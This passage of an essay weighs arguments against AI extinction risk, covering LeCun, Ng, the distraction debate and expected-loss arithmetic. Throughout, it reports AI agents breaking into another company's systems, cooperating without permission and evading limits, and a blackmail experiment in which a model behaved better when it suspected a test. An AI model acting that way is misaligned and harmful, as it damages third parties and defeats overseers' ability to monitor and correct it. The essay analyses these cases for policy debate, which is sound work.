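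The agents were very good at breaking into computers but had poor judgement about whether to do it, so the slogan presents a false choice between "too stupid" and "too smart". Domingos's proposal to make machines more intelligent would help only if their judgement improved along with their skill. In OpenAI's training runs, the model's unwanted probing had increased instead.

### Why the incident can't show a danger of extinction

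The July break-in is good evidence that AI agents can already do serious damage that nobody asked for, and that a leading company can fail to notice for a week. An existential catastrophe would require much more. The agents were trying to pass a test. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what was happening. They had no apparent plan for surviving without people. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

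Cotra's "more than 50%" is a comparison of how agents behaved with how they would behave in a takeover, not a probability, and the remaining steps could be much harder than the earlier ones. If each of her four steps has a 50% chance of happening once the one before it has happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, the total is about 41%. The incident provides some evidence about the first step, since agents worked together for days without permission, but very little about whether a hidden group could take over a company or an army.

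The shutdown also offers little reassurance. OpenAI stopped agents that had barely tried to hide from people, and only after their victim had gone public. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained high-level access to OpenAI's systems by using material that earlier agents had left behind, so one group's work can help another even after the first has stopped. Cotra's forecast would have much stronger support if agents hid from human investigators and kept running after a company had tried to shut them down.

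## Whether a distant or unlikely risk deserves attention now

LeCun and Ng think superintelligence is unlikely to threaten anyone soon, and they conclude that people shouldn't put much effort into addressing the danger now. That conclusion needs a further premise. A householder who thinks a fire is unlikely this year still tests her smoke alarm, because the test takes little effort and a fire could do great damage. Some critics treat AI differently because they think nobody can do useful work on such a remote danger, or on a machine that has no design yet. Others say that talk of extinction is itself harmful.

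### Mars and the asteroid

Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars is about whether working on it now would be productive. He told Splinter that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but "I don't know how to productively work on that." When he repeated the comparison in March 2016, he said he had no objection to other people starting committees on the question but didn't want to be on one (Fortune, 2016). That is a sensible way for one engineer to choose what to work on, but it doesn't show that nobody should work on the problem.

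Mars is also an unusually favorable example for Ng's argument. A colony would have a thousand people long before it had a billion, its growth would be easy to track, and the colonists could build more housing once it got crowded. Waiting is safe when a problem grows slowly and visibly and can still be fixed late. Ng would need to show that the risk from AI meets these conditions too. Also, nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas LeCun and others are trying to build human-level AI.

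Stuart Russell replies that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in about fifty years, nobody would say it was too soon to worry. His example shows that distance in time is not enough to justify waiting. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and nobody can calculate how AI will develop. A closer comparison is the search for undiscovered asteroids. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, although it knew of none on a collision course.

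How long people can safely wait depends on how long the work takes. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in 10, 20 or 40 years, and reliable safeguards take 15 years to develop. If researchers start now, they finish in time in two cases out of three. If they start in ten years, they finish in year 25, in time for only one. The delay halves their chance of being ready, even though the average arrival date is more than 23 years away.

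Ng could answer that the example assumes early work is as useful as later work. If researchers can't make progress until they have the machine to study, starting now gains nothing.

### Making a machine safe before it exists

According to TechSpot, LeCun said in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but that designing a reliable one takes "real talent and real expertise". He also argued against early regulation, likening it to regulating jet airlines before they existed, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* (2023).

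He is right that nobody in 1930 could have chosen the alloy for a turbine blade, even though Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet that January. But some of what later made jets safe didn't depend on their design. August Wöhler had studied how railway axles crack under repeated loads in the 1850s and 1860s, and Britain had appointed an inspector of air accidents by 1915. Research on how to test AI agents, or on who should investigate when one breaks into a company's systems, could similarly remain useful after the current designs are replaced.

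LeCun's forecasts have also weakened the analogy. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a 2016 post in which LeCun wrote that any risk of an AI apocalypse was at least "another few decades in the future". He has since said that human-level AI could come within five to ten years. He doesn't think such a machine would be dangerous, so he hasn't contradicted himself, but anyone who relied on those few decades as a safety margin has lost much of it.

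Engineers made jet engines safe largely by studying failures. In 1989 a fan disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa and disabled the plane's hydraulic controls. The crew reached the airport at Sioux City, but 112 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing. Investigators recovered the disk, traced the crack to a flaw in the titanium, and recommended better ways of making and inspecting disks. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview that this sort of trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

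The method requires somebody to survive, examine the wreckage and repair the other aircraft, so it can't correct an error that kills everybody or permanently takes control away from people. LeCun could answer that AI will have many smaller failures first, and that the break-in at Hugging Face was one. Learning from such failures will work if they come before the large ones and resemble them. A worried reader might reply that neither is guaranteed, and that there is a particular reason to doubt the resemblance.

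In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude threatened blackmail far less often when it wrote that it was probably in a test, whereas a cracked disk behaves no better when engineers are watching it.

LeCun has also written that nobody can just "solve" alignment in four years, because engineers achieve reliability through continuous refinement. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. If he is right, the work will be slow, which is a reason to start now on whatever parts people can already do.

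### Whether people could stop later

Waiting would also be safe if people could rely on stopping in time. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe this as an argument about checkpoints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, automate the economy that supplies its chips and electricity, give it access to terrible weapons, and then fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

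Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work after somebody has built a superintelligence, because it could persuade people to help it or find resources without them. This argument will not persuade a critic who rejects the premise of a leap beyond human intelligence, since a machine only as clever as people would find both much harder. Earlier checkpoints are more promising, but they work only if somebody recognises them and has the authority to stop. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the July break-in, but the tests continued. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee considered extinction fears exaggerated, but also said that catastrophe could not be ruled out and that early-warning indicators were lacking. People have to develop such indicators and decide who can order a halt before they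 reach the checkpoint.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In a 2023 article in Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender urged people to focus on the real harm AI causes instead of "end-of-humanity hype". They argued that speculation about the future diverts attention from harms already documented, and that this suits technology companies. The editors of Nature made a similar case the same year. *Big bang, low bar* quotes them as calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

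Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talking about existential risk: increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies steer discussion toward the future, and leading politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist. They find little evidence for any of these. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives have long been influential in other industries, and in tobacco and energy they used that influence to play risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

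(One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.)

Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. They cite growing or steady interest in AI ethics as a sign that talk of extinction hasn't distracted people from present harms. But if ChatGPT increased interest in everything to do with AI, interest in present harms might have grown even faster without that talk. They also concede that there are some trade-offs, since removing biased data from a training set may do nothing about a machine that escapes control.

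An experiment can estimate what people would have thought without reading about existential risk, because the researchers decide who reads what. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what harm AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

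The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
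| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
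| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction without making them reliably less worried about anything else. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the 5% threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

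This is good evidence about what people feel just after reading a few headlines, but the critics are worried about years of coverage and its effect on governments and funders. A survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to both, and a parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for welfare algorithms. To test for this trade-off, researchers would have to follow budgets and bills over time. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The participants were also all American or British, so the results are weak evidence about people in poorer countries. The article that cites the House of Lords gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation was already a problem before language models,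 and argues that a fear centred on rich countries can ignore suffering that is already happening.

Campaigners trying to prevent extinction from AI also have a reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to engage the public with AI governance, say that messages about extinction haven't produced sustained mobilisation. People's concern rises more in response to messages about jobs, relationships or mental health.

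### Frightened students and captured regulators

In 2026, LeCun complained that the warnings hurt people. He told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, that a small proportion of high-school students are "actually kind of depressed" from reading that AI will cause human extinction. The fear has also affected people who work on AI. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at leading AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, calls the warnings irresponsible and puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%.

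LeCun gives no figures, but some people are very likely distressed. That may or may not be a reason to keep quiet, depending on whether the danger is real. A doctor who wrongly tells a healthy patient that she is dying hurts her for nothing, but hiding a treatable illness is worse. Huang's 0% would settle the question if he could support it. Without that support, the distress is a reason to speak carefully, and especially not to present a possibility to teenagers as a certainty.

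LeCun also thinks that AI companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that keep out competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. He is mainly worried for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, and a US senator called for tougher regulation. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to push for rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. A year later he wrote that Amodei had been hyping the dangers for years "so that open models would be made illegal". Amodei had said in July 2026 that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*.

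LeCun's account of the companies' motives is not entirely consistent. He told Axios that AI executives have a vested interest in making their products seem powerful, but told Forlini that their warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be true if the warnings impress investors and regulators but put off everybody else. A motive for saying something doesn't make it false, and Hinton left Google so that he could criticise AI more freely, which is hard to explain as a commercial strategy. Huang and LeCun have interests too, since Huang sells the chips that AI companies need and LeCun's company is betting on a rival to language models.

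Safety rules can favour large companies even when those companies oppose them, so the stronger part of the argument about regulatory capture doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for safety tests that cost $2 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $10 million. Legislators can reduce this effect by applying the most expensive rules only to the most capable models. Open-weight developers are harder to treat fairly because, as Amodei told the Senate in 2023, nobody can monitor or withdraw a model after an uncontrolled release. A rule that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would in practice forbid them to publish its weights. People who worry about capture and people who worry about catastrophe disagree about such a rule.

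### What a small chance of extinction adds up to

The usual case for acting on an unlikely danger multiplies its probability by the loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 5% chance of superintelligence arriving within ten years, and a 5% chance that it would cause human extinction if it did:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

0.0025 × 8 billion people = 20 million expected deaths

The 20 million deaths are an average over a 0.25% chance that everybody dies this way and a 99.75% chance that nobody does. Somebody who holds these views can call extinction very unlikely, as most critics do, and still have reason to take it as seriously as a disaster that would certainly kill 20 million people.

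An obvious objection is that the probabilities are invented, and the answer is extremely sensitive to them.

| Chance of arrival within ten years | Chance of extinction if it arrives | Combined chance | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 80,000 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 20 million |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 160 million |

Reasonable people could defend any of these rows, and the last figure is 2,000 times the first. Surveys of researchers can't settle which row is right, so a government can't use this calculation to decide how much to spend. But people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. Anyone who thinks the danger deserves no effort is assuming that the chance is close to zero or that effort would be useless, and ought to say which.

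Another objection is that this kind of reasoning lets tiny chances of enormous losses dominate every choice. If we count future generations and suppose they could include 10^16 people, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction comes to ten million expected deaths. Anyone with a frightening enough story could then demand unlimited resources. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet, and no amount of doubt about the stranger seems to justify refusing.

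It is reasonable to distrust arguments of that kind. The example above doesn't rely on them, because it counts only people who are alive now and its 0.25% is not a tiny probability. About one American home in 400 has a fire each year, and owners consider it reasonable to insure against that risk. The objection is much stronger against someone who admits that the chance is one in a billion and still wants AI to take priority over everything else.

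The most serious objection is Ng's, that present work might not help. Suppose $1 billion of safety research would reduce the risk in the middle row by a hundredth. It would prevent 200,000 expected deaths at $5,000 each, which compares well with good medical charities. If it reduced the risk by only a hundred-thousandth, it would prevent 200 expected deaths at $5 million each, and the money would do far more good elsewhere. Nobody can measure which estimate is closer to the truth. Work can also backfire, and Nature's editors argued that doomsday talk fuels a race between countries by making AI sound powerful.

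Ng's doubt was better justified in 2015 than it is now, because researchers then had few machines to study that could do anything like what they feared. They can now study agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Lessons from these agents may not apply to a future design such as LeCun's, but Byrnes found problems in that design by reading a description of it.

The calculation also has to include the harm precautions could do. LeCun expects AI to help cure cancer, and if he is right, delaying AI would lead to deaths too. A small risk can therefore justify research and better security, which are fairly cheap, without justifying a halt to AI development.

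### Measures that both camps could support

Swoboda and colleagues discuss another argument against special work on superintelligence, which holds that AI can cause a catastrophe only if people are careless, foolish or malicious. On this view, reducing those failings should be enough, and it is worth doing anyway. The argument fits LeCun's view of the July break-in. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the catastrophic scenarios to find out which failings matter most. For example, a company that thinks only about ordinary bugs might not check whether its agents are passing messages to each other.

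Even so, some measures make sense on either view. Etzioni and Tegmark disagreed about what happened in July, but both supported limiting what agents can reach. A company's bookkeeping agent, for example, has to read invoices and prepare payments, but it doesn't have to send the money itself or install software. Having a person approve each payment limits the damage whether the agent misreads an invoice, follows instructions that a criminal has hidden in one, or has learned an aim that nobody intended, so the company doesn't need to know which of these is most likely. However, agents are less useful when they have to ask for approval. Somebody also has to monitor whether the limits work, because OpenAI's agents got past limits that were supposed to hold.

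Independent oversight also has broad appeal. Outside researchers showed how weak Epic's sepsis model was, but only after hospitals had relied on it for years. An outside evaluator with the power to delay a test might have stopped OpenAI from restarting its hacking tests days before the break-in. LeCun's fear of regulatory capture is a good reason to make such evaluators independent of the largest companies, which could otherwise help write the tests their rivals must pass.

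LeCun's comparison with aviation also supports a duty to report accidents. Jets became safer partly because investigators published what they found, so one airline could learn from another's crash. For weeks, OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German website. A reporting rule would help both people who want to count wrongful benefit decisions and people who want early signs of agents escaping control, without requiring either group to accept the other's forecast.
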